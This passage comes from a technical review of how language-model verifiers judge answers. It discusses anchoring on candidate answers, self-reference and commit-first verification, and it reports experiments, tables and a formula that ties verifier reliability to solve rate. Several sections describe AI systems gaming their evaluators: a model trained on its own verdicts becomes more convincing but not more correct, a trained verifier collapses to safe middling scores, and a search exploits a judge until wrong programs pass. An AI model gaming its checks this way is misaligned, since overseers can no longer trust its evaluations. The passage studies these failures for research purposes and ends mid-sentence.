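Each r is the ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between solving and judging, 0.5 between solving and the candidate's correctness, and 0.6 between judging and the candidate's correctness. The partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.69, or about 0.14, so most of the apparent relationship between solving and judging came from whether the candidate was correct.

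Eleven verifiers on three datasets give 33 partial correlations. Under the ordinary prompt, 25 were below 0.3, eight were between 0.3 and 0.5, and none was higher. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The GSM8K values deserve less weight because the best verifiers failed so few of its questions.

#### What self-reference changed

The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average when the verifier used its own answer as the reference. It exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases and stayed below 0.3 in only one. The table gives the range across the eleven verifiers.

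| Measure | Solve first, candidate in view | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, GSM8K | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| Partial correlation, MMLU-Pro | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Partial correlation, MT-Bench writing | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| F1 on wrong candidates, MMLU-Pro questions the verifier solved | 0.46 to 0.75 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

The last row is the most relevant to anchoring. If the scores are F1 scores, as assumed above, the false acceptance rate in this group fell from 40–70% to 6–36%. If they are accuracies, it fell from 25–54% to 3–22%. Most of the self-reference scores were above 0.90.

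The size of this improvement partly reflects how Lin and colleagues chose the group. They counted a question as solved if the verifier's separate answer was right, then used that answer as the reference, so the reference in this group is always correct. The result shows that a verifier given its own correct answer usually uses it, which it often failed to do under the ordinary prompt. The candidate still had some influence, because verifiers accepted some wrong answers even with a correct reference. In live use, nobody knows which questions the verifier has solved correctly.

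Self-reference made verifiers' judgments worse on questions they had answered incorrectly. For example, a verifier that had answered 11 for Leo's apples would tend to reject a candidate answer of 17 because it didn't match. Verifiers did best on correct candidates under the ordinary prompt, but under self-reference they did best when their own answer was correct. Across all of MMLU-Pro, self-reference beat the ordinary prompt only for verifiers that solved more than about 50% of the questions. This threshold will differ between datasets, according to the paper.

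A higher partial correlation is not always an improvement, because it also rises when a verifier gets worse on the questions it can't solve. The writing questions, where the answer is the first reply, the second reply or a tie, may be an example. If the verifier and the candidate are both wrong, they have only two wrong options to choose from and will often pick the same one. The reference then makes the candidate's mistake look correct. With more options, two wrong answers are more likely to differ, so the verifier more often rejects the candidate correctly even though its own answer is wrong. This could help explain why the correlation reached 0.93 on the writing questions but only 0.59 on MMLU-Pro.

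#### Less anchored, or anchored on itself?

Self-reference could work by making the verifier anchor less on the candidate answer, or by making it anchor more strongly on its own. The prompt calls the verifier's earlier answer a "reference answer" without saying that the verifier wrote it. Readers normally assume a reference answer is correct, and a model trained on human text may do the same. The worse results on unsolved questions fit the second explanation, but they would also occur if the verifier weighed both answers sensibly and was wrong about the problem.

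A developer can test whether the label gives the verifier's own answer too much authority by running the judging call with a different one, such as "an earlier attempt, which may be wrong". If correct candidates fare better under the new label when the verifier's own answer is wrong, the original label gave that answer too much authority. Lin and colleagues' published prompts don't include such a version, or a control for the extra attempt. Self-reference has the verifier solve the question twice, once alone and once while judging, so some of the gain might come from the second attempt and not from keeping the candidate out of the first.

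### Verifiers trained to solve before judging

Training a verifier to solve the problem first might work where instructing it to do so fails. Two projects in 2025 tried this training with reward models, which judge answers so that another model can learn from the judgments. In both, the verifier already had the candidate answers in its context when it wrote its own solution, so neither project used self-reference as defined here.

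In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose the better of two answers. Each model first classifies the question as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning question, it writes its own solution and evaluates both answers against it, while for a chat question it writes grading criteria. The models first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, with OpenAI's o3 correcting the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for choosing the better answer and penalised them for choosing the worse one.

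This training discourages the kind of copying seen in GPT-4, since a model that copies a wrong solution will tend to choose the wrong answer and lose reward. But the reward depends only on the final choice, so a model that copies a correct solution gets the same reward as one that works it out. Training therefore doesn't require the model to solve the problem independently.

The closest thing to a test of the solving step is a comparison of Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy under different training methods. Accuracy was measured on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

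| Version | Accuracy on reasoning pairs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94.4% |
| The same, writing grading criteria for every question | 94.2% |
| The same, but solving reasoning questions first | 96.3% |
| The same, after imitating stronger models | 95.2% |

The version that solves the question first was about two points more accurate than either of the previous two versions, with roughly a third fewer errors. But it also classifies questions and no longer writes grading criteria for reasoning questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to classification, which they say gives the model clearer guidance. The gain is also small next to the eight points from reinforcement learning alone.

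Another comparison in the paper suggests that an explicit solving step may matter less for models that already reason at length. The version built on a DeepSeek-distilled model received a shorter prompt, which as printed has no instruction to solve first. It scored 91.8% on the math questions in RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark, while the version with the instruction scored 80.2%. The two versions were built on different models, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

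In the second project, *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. They prompted the models to write a reference answer only "when helpful", and the reward again depended on the verdict. The trained judges often wrote their own reference answers and compared the candidates with them. On pairs of answers to competition mathematics problems, the larger judge chose correctly 86.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% before this training. This gain is the effect of the training as a whole. The paper compares different rewards, prompts and forms of verdict, but both prompts include the option of writing a reference answer, so the comparison can't show what that step contributes.

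One version of J1 is closer to the verifiers discussed here, because it sees a single answer and scores it from 0 to 10. Its prompt asks for an example of an ideal answer "if possible". On a benchmark of verifiable questions, the smaller model scored the right answer above the wrong one in 53.8% of pairs, up from 42.9% before training, and gave the two equal scores in 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues trained and tested this version on whether it ranks two answers correctly, so the results don't show how often it would accept a wrong answer shown alone. The other results in this part have the same limitation, since a judge that knows one of two answers is better has an easier task than a verifier that must accept or reject a single answer.

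Some work from 2026 trains one model to both solve and verify but keeps the tasks separate. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model solves questions in some training examples and judges a finished solution in others, where its reward depends only on the judgment. The judge in *ReSI-Math* (2026) likewise predicts whether a shown solution is correct "instead of generating a new solution". These methods may improve the verifier's knowledge, but they don't ensure that it has its own answer before it reads the candidate.

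Training a model to solve and verify at the same time can also go wrong. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a model as both solver and verifier on each batch of its own solutions, and rewards the verifier only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Without that cutoff, the verifier learned to give every solution a safe score near 0.5. When training included pairs of two wrong solutions, the solver could drift towards empty answers, because the verifier earned an easy reward for rejecting them. Such a verifier could look accurate while losing the ability to solve questions, which it needs to produce its own reference answers.

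None of these studies isolates the effect of solving before seeing the candidate. A direct test would have one trained verifier write a solution, then judge a wrong candidate with that solution as the reference. The verifier would write the solution from the question alone in one condition and with the candidate in view in the other. The judging prompt, the number of calls and the label on the reference would stay the same, so the difference in false acceptance rates would show how much seeing the candidate early matters.

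## Committing to an answer before the candidate is shown

In self-reference, the verifier chooses between its own answer and the candidate's. Commit-first verification instead decides the verdict by checking whether the two answers match.

### The procedure

1. Give the verifier the question alone, in a fresh context, and ask it to finish with its answer in a fixed format, such as "My answer: 17".
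2. Have a program extract that answer and store it. If there is no answer to extract, run step 1 again or reject the candidate.
3. Reveal the candidate only now, and don't let the verifier change the stored answer.
4. Compare the two final answers. Accept the candidate if they match and reject it if they don't.

A program can compare numbers or multiple-choice letters, but a model may be needed when equivalent answers look different, such as 0.5 and ½. That model should be given only the two final answers and should output only whether they are equivalent. If it can also judge which one is right, the protocol reverts to self-reference.

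With exact matching, the verifier accepts a wrong candidate only when it has made the same mistake, so the false acceptance rate is the error coincidence rate. It also rejects a correct candidate whenever its own answer is wrong, whereas with self-reference it could notice its mistake when it read a better solution.

Fixing the evidence before the verdict does not by itself improve the verdict. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 choose the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons with known human preferences. In one version, a single call listed criteria and evidence and then gave a verdict. In another, a first call read both answers and recorded the evidence without naming a winner, and a second call chose from that record alone. Compared with the single call, using two calls lowered agreement with the human preferences by 4.3 points for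 Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5, and the verdict changed with the order of the answers 8 to 10 points more often.

Singh's frozen record is almost the reverse of a committed answer, because the model writes it with both answers in view and the call that decides can't go back to them to repair an omission. The second version also adds a call and removes the source text, so the experiment can't show which change did the harm. Human preference is also a different target from correctness. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that freezing a record protects against anchoring when the model wrote that record after reading the candidates.

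### Zhou's test on school mathematics

The main measurement of committing first comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which studies models that train on their own verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered questions from GSM8K four times each and then judged its own answers without a reference. Training pushed it towards the answers it accepted and away from those it rejected. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

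The low accuracy probably came from making the model answer in a terse format with its reasoning switched off. When the same model solved the questions as a verifier, it got 93% right, so it had the knowledge to reject most of the wrong answers. Those wrong answers are a hard test because training had selected them for getting past this verifier.

| What the verifier did | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Answers in the test |
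|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the candidate | 91% | 97% | 1,319 |
| Received an instruction to solve the problem and reject if unsure, then scored | 71.9% | – | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer first, with the candidate in view; a match decided | 1.2% | – | 128 |
| Solved the question without the candidate; a match decided | 1.0–1.2% | 97% | 1,319 |

Zhou uses "commit-first" for the version that writes its own answer with the candidate in view. The "blind-solve" version, which solves without seeing the candidate, is closer to the procedure above. It accepted about as many correct answers as ordinary scoring did, so it did not visibly increase false rejections. Other remedies accepted far more of the same wrong answers. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77%, and a panel of three models from different families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55%.

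The 1.2% rate for committing with the candidate in view comes from a single false acceptance among about 90 wrong answers, out of 128 answers in total. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 6%, which is still far below 72%.

#### Was it anchoring?

Zhou concludes that anchoring caused the false acceptances, because the same verifier, with the same candidate in view, stopped making them once it had to commit to an answer first. But the acceptance rule changed too. When the verifier was only instructed to solve the problem, it still scored the candidate, whereas in the commit-first version acceptance depended on whether the candidate matched the verifier's answer. The matching rule would prevent false acceptances just as well if the verifier simply tended to say "correct".

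Zhou also argues from a limit on false acceptances. A verifier that solves independently and requires a match accepts a wrong candidate only if its own answer is wrong:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − solve rate

If a verifier solves 93% of questions independently and accepts only candidates that match its own answers, it would accept at most 7% of wrong candidates (strictly, the solve rate should be measured on the questions with wrong candidates). This verifier accepted 72%, so it was not judging by solving independently and matching. The result doesn't show whether the candidate swayed the verifier or the verifier would have accepted almost anything.

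The amount of reasoning may differ as well. The ordinary scoring prompt already included the instruction to "solve the problem independently", but it capped the reply at 256 tokens and required the score before the explanation. If the version with the stronger instruction kept that cap and order, the verifier had to give a score before writing any working, and some of the fall from 72% to 1% could come from letting the model work the problem out. A test with equal room to reason in both versions would settle this.

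Asking a verifier to commit to an answer first can also fail if the candidate is already in the prompt. As Singh points out, the order of a reasoning model's visible output does not reveal the order in which it decided. The model can read the candidate, adopt its answer and then write "My answer" as though it had worked alone, much as GPT-4 did with a chatbot's miscount in 2023. Sending the question in a separate call, without the candidate, prevents this. Such copying was rare in Zhou's test, where 97% of the committed answers were right, but it could be more common on harder questions.

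#### Other models, training and code

The result held for a second model family. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 3.5% of wrong answers when it committed to its own answer first. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers rose from 8 to 91 percentage points, which implies that it accepted about 94% of the correct ones.

Zhou then used the blind-solve verdict as the training reward. In three runs, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With ordinary scoring as the reward, false acceptance rose from 65% to 89% on the same set of questions. The blind-solve reward prevented inflated scores, but the solver's accuracy stayed roughly flat with either reward. A solver can't learn to persuade a verifier that never reads its working, though it could still learn to make the same mistakes as the verifier.

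Committing was less effective for code, where two correct programs rarely look alike. The verifier first sketched its own algorithm and then scored 16 candidate programs for each of 120 problems. Zhou measured by how much the pass rate of the selected programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced this excess from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but increased it from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Because the verifier still scored the candidates, this version resembles self-reference as much as commit-first verification.

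### What evaluation software uses by default

Commit-first verification is uncommon in the software that developers start from. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 27 default judge configurations in eight evaluation frameworks, including LangChain, MLflow and OpenAI Evals. Three were for subjective tasks, where an answer fixed in advance has no clear meaning. A configuration counted as commit-first if it made the judge state its own answer before any comparison and accepted only candidates that matched that answer. None of the other 24 met both conditions, and each put the question, the candidate and any reference into a single call and asked for an overall judgement.

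Thirteen of the 24 prompts supply a reference answer. Nine tell the judge to reason step by step with the candidate answer already in view. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they descend from one prompt that projects copied from each other.

Gozel calls these nine "the version that does not work", citing Zhou's 0.719, but that conclusion is too strong to draw from one small model with a possible limit on its reasoning. In the 2023 test with GPT-4, an instruction to solve the problem first more than halved the failures. Reasoning with the material in view is still unreliable, though. When Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reason step by step about the compliance messages, it switched to the wrong label on 13% of the messages it had judged correctly when shown no label, compared with 10% under the ordinary prompt.

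The audit covers defaults, which developers often modify, so it does not show how many deployed verifiers commit first. Gozel also says that the judge in Zhou's commit-first version first gets the question alone, but this is true only of blind-solve.

### A search that optimises against the verifier

Gozel then tested what happens when a search repeatedly selects whatever a verifier scores highly. The verifier was a default scorer, DeepEval's *G-Eval*, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its model. According to its documentation, the model follows a list of evaluation steps, optionally with a rubric, and returns one score from 0 to 1. The default pass mark is 0.5. DeepEval says it runs more than 10 million of these evaluations a day. In the documentation's main correctness example, the judge compares the output with an expected answer, but Gozel's search had no access to correct answers.

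Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Each run had 12 rounds of eight programs, 96 in all, and the two best programs so far served as the starting point for the next round. The score that decided which were best was:

score = ½ × share of visible tests passed + ½ × verifier's score

A second set of tests, hidden from the search, checked whether each program was correct. Gozel counted a program as "diverged" if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passes every visible test gets 0.5 for that, so it reaches 0.8 if the verifier gives it at least 0.6.

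In the commit-first runs, the verifier solved each task once before the search began, and that solution was the standard for all 96 programs. Gozel ran each condition twice on the two tasks where any programs diverged.

| | Default verifier | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Interval merging: programs diverged, of 96 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Interval merging: correctness in the last round | 0.667 in both runs | 1.0 in both runs |
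| Duration parsing: programs diverged, of 96 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |
| Duration parsing: correctness in the last round | 1.0 in both runs | 0.958 in one run, 0.667 in the other |

On the other two tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the first round, so the verifier had no wrong ones to accept. The 96 programs in a run are also far from independent, because later ones descend from earlier winners. The difference between 90 and 0 is therefore more like one search going wrong and another going right than like 90 separate errors.

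#### The interval bug

The interval task asks for a function that merges closed intervals when they overlap or touch. The usual method sorts the intervals by their starting points and compares each start with the end of the interval before it. If the start is no later than that end, the two belong together:

- correct rule: merge if start ≤ previous end
- rule in the winning program: merge if start ≤ previous end + 1

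The two rules give different results for the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct rule keeps them separate because 3 is greater than 2. The winning program's rule merges them because 3 equals 2 + 1, and the result, (1, 4), wrongly includes everything between 2 and 3. The visible test for touching intervals used (1, 2) and (2, 3), which both rules correctly merge into (1, 3). No other visible test distinguished the two rules either.

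The verifier gave the program a perfect score, with an explanation that the faulty condition "correctly handles touching intervals", citing the merging of (1, 2) and (3, 4) as an example. The mistake may have looked reasonable because the extra 1 would be right for ranges of whole numbers, such as days of the month, where nothing lies between 2 and 3.

Although the praise looks like anchoring, the verifier may have misunderstood the task without any influence from the candidate. When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to solve the task directly, only one of three attempts was correct, and the other two contained versions of the same misconception. Committing first still worked, because the committed solution passed all three hidden tests. (The earliest commit-first runs have no record of the committed solution.) If Opus 4.8 solves this task one time in three, it would commit to a correct solution in both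 runs only one time in nine. The perfect result may therefore be partly luck, and in other runs the verifier could have committed to a solution with the bug and judged the candidate against it.

#### When the committed answer is wrong

On duration parsing (turning text into a length of time), the committed solution wrongly accepted malformed text. Candidates with the same fault therefore matched the standard, and candidates that correctly rejected such text differed from it. With the default verifier, both searches had recovered by the last round and were producing only correct programs. With the faulty standard, one search ended at 0.667 correctness even though its programs scored 0.99.

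Gozel describes commit-first judging as moving the anchor from the candidate to the judge's own answer. If that answer is wrong, a search that rewards matches will select candidates that repeat the mistake, so a shared mistake becomes more likely than it would be by chance. A low error coincidence rate measured before a solver optimises against the committed answer can therefore understate the risk.

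The committed solution also scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the final programs, and Gozel takes this as a sign that the search had settled on the verifier's error. That is plausible, but the task had only three hidden tests, so any program that failed exactly one of them would score 0.667. Gozel also doesn't explain how two programs were judged to match, and hasn't published the judging prompts or the search code. If a model did the judging, some of the extra divergence could come from its mistakes rather than from the committed solution.

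#### How much weight the experiment can bear

Gozel, the sole author, is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which creates a commercial interest in showing that common ones fail. However, the tasks, both sets of tests and a record of every candidate are public, and rerunning the hidden tests on all 1,642 stored candidates reproduced the recorded scores. Two of the 13 hidden tests checked for something the task descriptions didn't require, but removing them doesn't change any of the counts of diverged programs.

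The selection of tasks is a bigger weakness. Before the paid runs, Gozel set a rule for admitting tasks, and it excluded all four. The generator solved one too easily, and the other three had hidden tests too coarse to measure a gap. Gozel reported all four anyway and called the rule a design error. With two usable tasks and two runs of each condition, the experiment shows that committing first can eliminate false acceptances or increase them, but not how often either happens. It also gives no false rejection rate, so it doesn't show how many correct programs were rejected under the faulty standard.

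### Testing the verifier in advance

Since the result depends on the committed answer, Gozel suggests checking beforehand whether the verifier can do the task. The check has the verifier solve each task three times and scores its solutions on tests it was not shown. For four tasks this took 12 calls, which cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Verifier | Interval merging solved | Duration parsing solved | Interval programs diverged, default verifier |
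|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 90 and 93 of 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 96 |

The smaller model, Haiku, did better on interval merging both as a solver and as a verifier, and it had no diverged programs when it committed first. Gozel concludes that reliability depends on the combination of judge and task, not on the model's size. That is sensible advice for choosing a verifier, but each Haiku result comes from a single run, and a difference between one success in three and three in three could easily be chance. The two models' settings also differed, because Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting, while Haiku presumably ran at the temperature of zero that the design called for. Haiku's three attempts may therefore have been nearly identical.

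Three attempts are too few for a decision, because one success in three is compatible with a true solve rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The probe's results were also a less clear guide than Gozel suggests. The result on duration parsing was a warning, but a developer who required the verifier to succeed in most attempts would have rejected commit-first verification on interval merging, where it worked perfectly.

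The idea is still useful with a larger sample. That sample needs reliable tests or answers, and writing them is likely to cost more than the calls. A developer who runs the paired test already has most of what the probe provides, because the test's first step records the verifier's unaided answers to every question.

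## How good the verifier's own answer has to be

Gozel's two usable tasks gave opposite results because the verifier committed to a correct solution on one and a faulty solution on the other. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the *RM-R1* team) work out how informative a verifier's verdicts can be, given how often it solves the question itself. Their model of ordinary judges without a reference answer assumes that the judge in effect solves the question and accepts any candidate that agrees with its solution. Commit-first verification does this explicitly, so the model fits it better than it fits most judges.

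### The model

Suppose a question has k possible answers, one of them correct. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The verifier reaches its own answer independently of the candidate, and that answer is correct with probability c, the solve rate.
2. When the verifier is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The verifier accepts the candidate if the two answers match and rejects it if they don't.

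A correct candidate passes whenever the verifier is also correct, which has probability c. A wrong candidate passes only if the verifier gives the same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1). With four options (k = 4) and a solve rate of 80% (c = 0.8), the verifier accepts 80% of correct candidates and 6.7% of wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues combine the two rates into one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Here the score is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". If T is the share of correct candidates accepted and F the share of wrong ones, then:

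AUC = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = ½(1 + T − F)

Putting in the model's two rates gives:

AUC = ½[1 + c − (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1)]

The AUC exceeds 0.5 only if c is greater than (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1), which simplifies to c > 1/k, so the verifier only has to solve questions more often than random guessing would. With four options and a solve rate of 30%, the AUC is 0.53 and the verifier rejects 70% of correct candidates. In Lin and colleagues' test on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, self-reference needed a solve rate of about 50% to help.

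When answers are free text, k has no practical limit, so two independent mistakes almost never match and the AUC approaches (1 + c) ÷ 2. Random noise in the scores moves the AUC towards 0.5, so the formula gives the maximum AUC rather than the expected one.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Anchoring breaks the first assumption. Suppose the verifier copies the candidate's answer half the time and otherwise solves the question independently. With four options and a solve rate of 80%, it accepts 90% of correct candidates and 53% of wrong ones, and the AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.68. A general bias towards judging candidates correct breaks the third assumption, as does a verifier that abandons its own answer after reading a persuasive candidate.

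Commit-first verification protects both of these assumptions, because the verifier answers before it sees the candidate and a program can enforce the match. It does nothing for the second assumption, which fails if the solver and the verifier tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore give a version of the formula that replaces (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1) with the error coincidence rate:

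AUC = ½(1 + c − error coincidence rate)

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates, of which 700 are correct, with c at 80% and four options.

| Error coincidence rate | AUC | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (independent errors) | 0.87 | 560 | 20 | 97% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 560 | 90 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 560 | 180 | 76% |

Since 70% of the candidates were correct before the check, the check in the last row raises that share by only six points. If the coincidence rate were 80%, equal to c, accepted candidates would be no more likely to be correct than rejected ones.

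In this version, c is the solve rate on questions where the candidate is correct, which can differ from the overall solve rate. A verifier that repeats 60% of the solver's mistakes can solve at most 40% of the questions the solver got wrong, so its overall solve rate in the last row is at most 68%. A developer should therefore measure the solve rate separately for correct and wrong candidates.

The same arithmetic shows how low the coincidence rate must be to reach a target. If p is the share of candidates that are correct and q is the desired share of accepted answers that are correct, then:

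highest tolerable coincidence rate = c × p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − q) ÷ q

For a target of 95%, the coincidence rate in the example can be at most about 10%. If the solver were right only 30% of the time, the limit would be just under 2%. A higher c reduces false rejections, but the coincidence rate determines how many wrong answers pass.

### Tests of the model

Chen and colleagues tested the model on a system that repeatedly rewrites the instructions for an AI agent and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the agent's score against an answer key. Claude Haiku ran the agent. Claude Sonnet judged the agent's answers without seeing the key, and its scores didn't affect which rewrites the system kept.

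An ordinary AUC can make a judge look better than it is, because it compares correct and wrong answers to different questions. Suppose a solver gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one has an AUC of 0.81 without reading any answers. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this effect and lowers the judge's AUC to 0.5. For Sonnet on factual questions, this correction lowered the AUC from 0.855 to 0.735. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a smaller drop, from 0.79 to 0.75, for a verifier of software fixes.

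| Task | Judge | Solve rate | Highest AUC the formula allows | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489, within questions |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735, within questions |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634, within questions |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735, across questions |
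| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794, across questions |

On research mathematics, where Sonnet solved little more than the 20% expected from guessing, its verdicts were no better than chance. The only result above the limit is Haiku's on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions. Chen and colleagues suggest two plausible explanations. The first is that the agent answered each GPQA question only once, so they could not make the within-question correction. The second is that Haiku may solve questions better when it can see a candidate answer. The second explanation weakens the test, because a higher solve rate that nobody has measured could explain almost any result above the limit.

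Four other judges showed the same broad pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the mathematics questions, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57, and 33% to 80% of the factual questions, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80. Four of their 12 results exceed the formula's limit. These are all uncorrected AUCs, and a correction as large as Sonnet's would bring the two on factual questions below the limit. The evidence is stronger for the general claim that a judge needs to be able to solve the task than for the exact formula.

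The solve rate is easy to overstate. Sonnet got 84.0% of GPQA-Diamond right counting only the questions it finished, but 62.6% counting unfinished questions as unsolved. On similar questions from a newer, less widely used benchmark, it got 54.7%. Commit-first verification needs an answer to compare, so unfinished questions should count as unsolved.

In a small follow-up, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which rewrites to keep. On factual questions, a judge with an AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful rewrites but rejected 44% of the good ones. A judge with an AUC of 0.620, which was not clearly better than chance, accepted a third of the harmful ones. On mathematics, a judge with an AUC of 0.425 accepted half of the harmful rewrites, and the agent's final score was 0.238, compared with 0.350 when the system chose at random. But on the factual questions, a better AUC did not lead to a better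 final score, which was 0.825 with the better judge, 0.842 with the worse one and 0.875 with random choices. With only two or three runs per condition, the study gives some evidence about which errors to expect but little about the final score.

### Does judging track solving?

The idea that good solvers make good judges is older than this model. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collected 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Judges had to pick the correct answer consistently when the order was reversed. The prompt told judges to write their own answer first, with both answers in view. Tan and colleagues also measured how often four models could solve the questions directly.

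| Model | Solved, all questions | Judged correctly, all pairs | Solved, coding | Judged correctly, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Tan and colleagues concluded that judging ability is "highly correlated" with solving ability. The overall figures fit that conclusion, but the results vary by category. All four models solved coding questions more often than they judged them correctly, but in mathematics judging was more accurate than solving. GPT-4o, for example, solved 59% of the mathematics questions and judged 75% correctly. A judge that relied on its own answer should judge correctly at least as often as it solves, because whenever its answer was correct, it could use that answer to identify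 the correct one in the pair. The coding judges fell well short of this, perhaps partly because it is hard to recognize two correct programs as equivalent.

A model can also score similarly on solving and judging while succeeding on different questions. If it solves 57% of the questions and judges 57% of the pairs correctly, it might do both on as few as 14% of the questions. Lin and colleagues compared the two abilities question by question and found a mostly weak link. JudgeBench therefore supports choosing a strong solver as the verifier, but not assuming that the model will use its ability to solve a question when it judges answers to it.

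### How often models make the same mistake

Models' errors are far from evenly scattered. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. This is not yet the error coincidence rate, which also depends on how often the verifier fails when the solver does:

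error coincidence rate = chance that the verifier is wrong when the candidate is wrong × chance that they agree when both are wrong

If the verifier fails on half the questions the solver got wrong, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, as in the middle row of the earlier table. The rate can be much higher when a model checks its own answer. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, models that solved the question again without seeing the candidate repeated the original error 79% of the time.

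Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for developer, architecture and size. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may match the solver's. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for marking other models, which amounts to commit-first verification. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer. Anchoring can't explain this, because the judges never saw the answers they were marking.

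How often two models give the same wrong answer depends heavily on the choice of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares repeated answers from pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond. Among the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share with the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs. The error coincidence rate for a pair is at least as high as this share, because that rate excludes cases where only the verifier was wrong.

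The subject of the questions also matters. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different developers solve the same questions separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. When they were unanimous, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the shared GPQA errors came from following a common convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

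A comparison of two studies suggests that reading the candidate causes more false acceptances in mathematics than shared mistakes do, although the studies used different models and thresholds. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. In Liu's test, all four models gave the same wrong answer on only about a tenth of the MATH-500 problems that the panel got wrong.

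Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly, by comparing the text of models' solutions, and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more like their own. Jin and colleagues found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each solver's errors were. At those odds, a verifier that accepted half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. The verifiers in both studies could see the candidate answer, so the results may reflect both shared mistakes and a preference for familiar reasoning.

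### Why more verifiers add less than expected

Asking several verifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same judge repeatedly and took a majority vote in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Most of the tasks were to choose the better of two answers, so the figures may differ for a verifier that checks one answer.

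Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes they were worth is:

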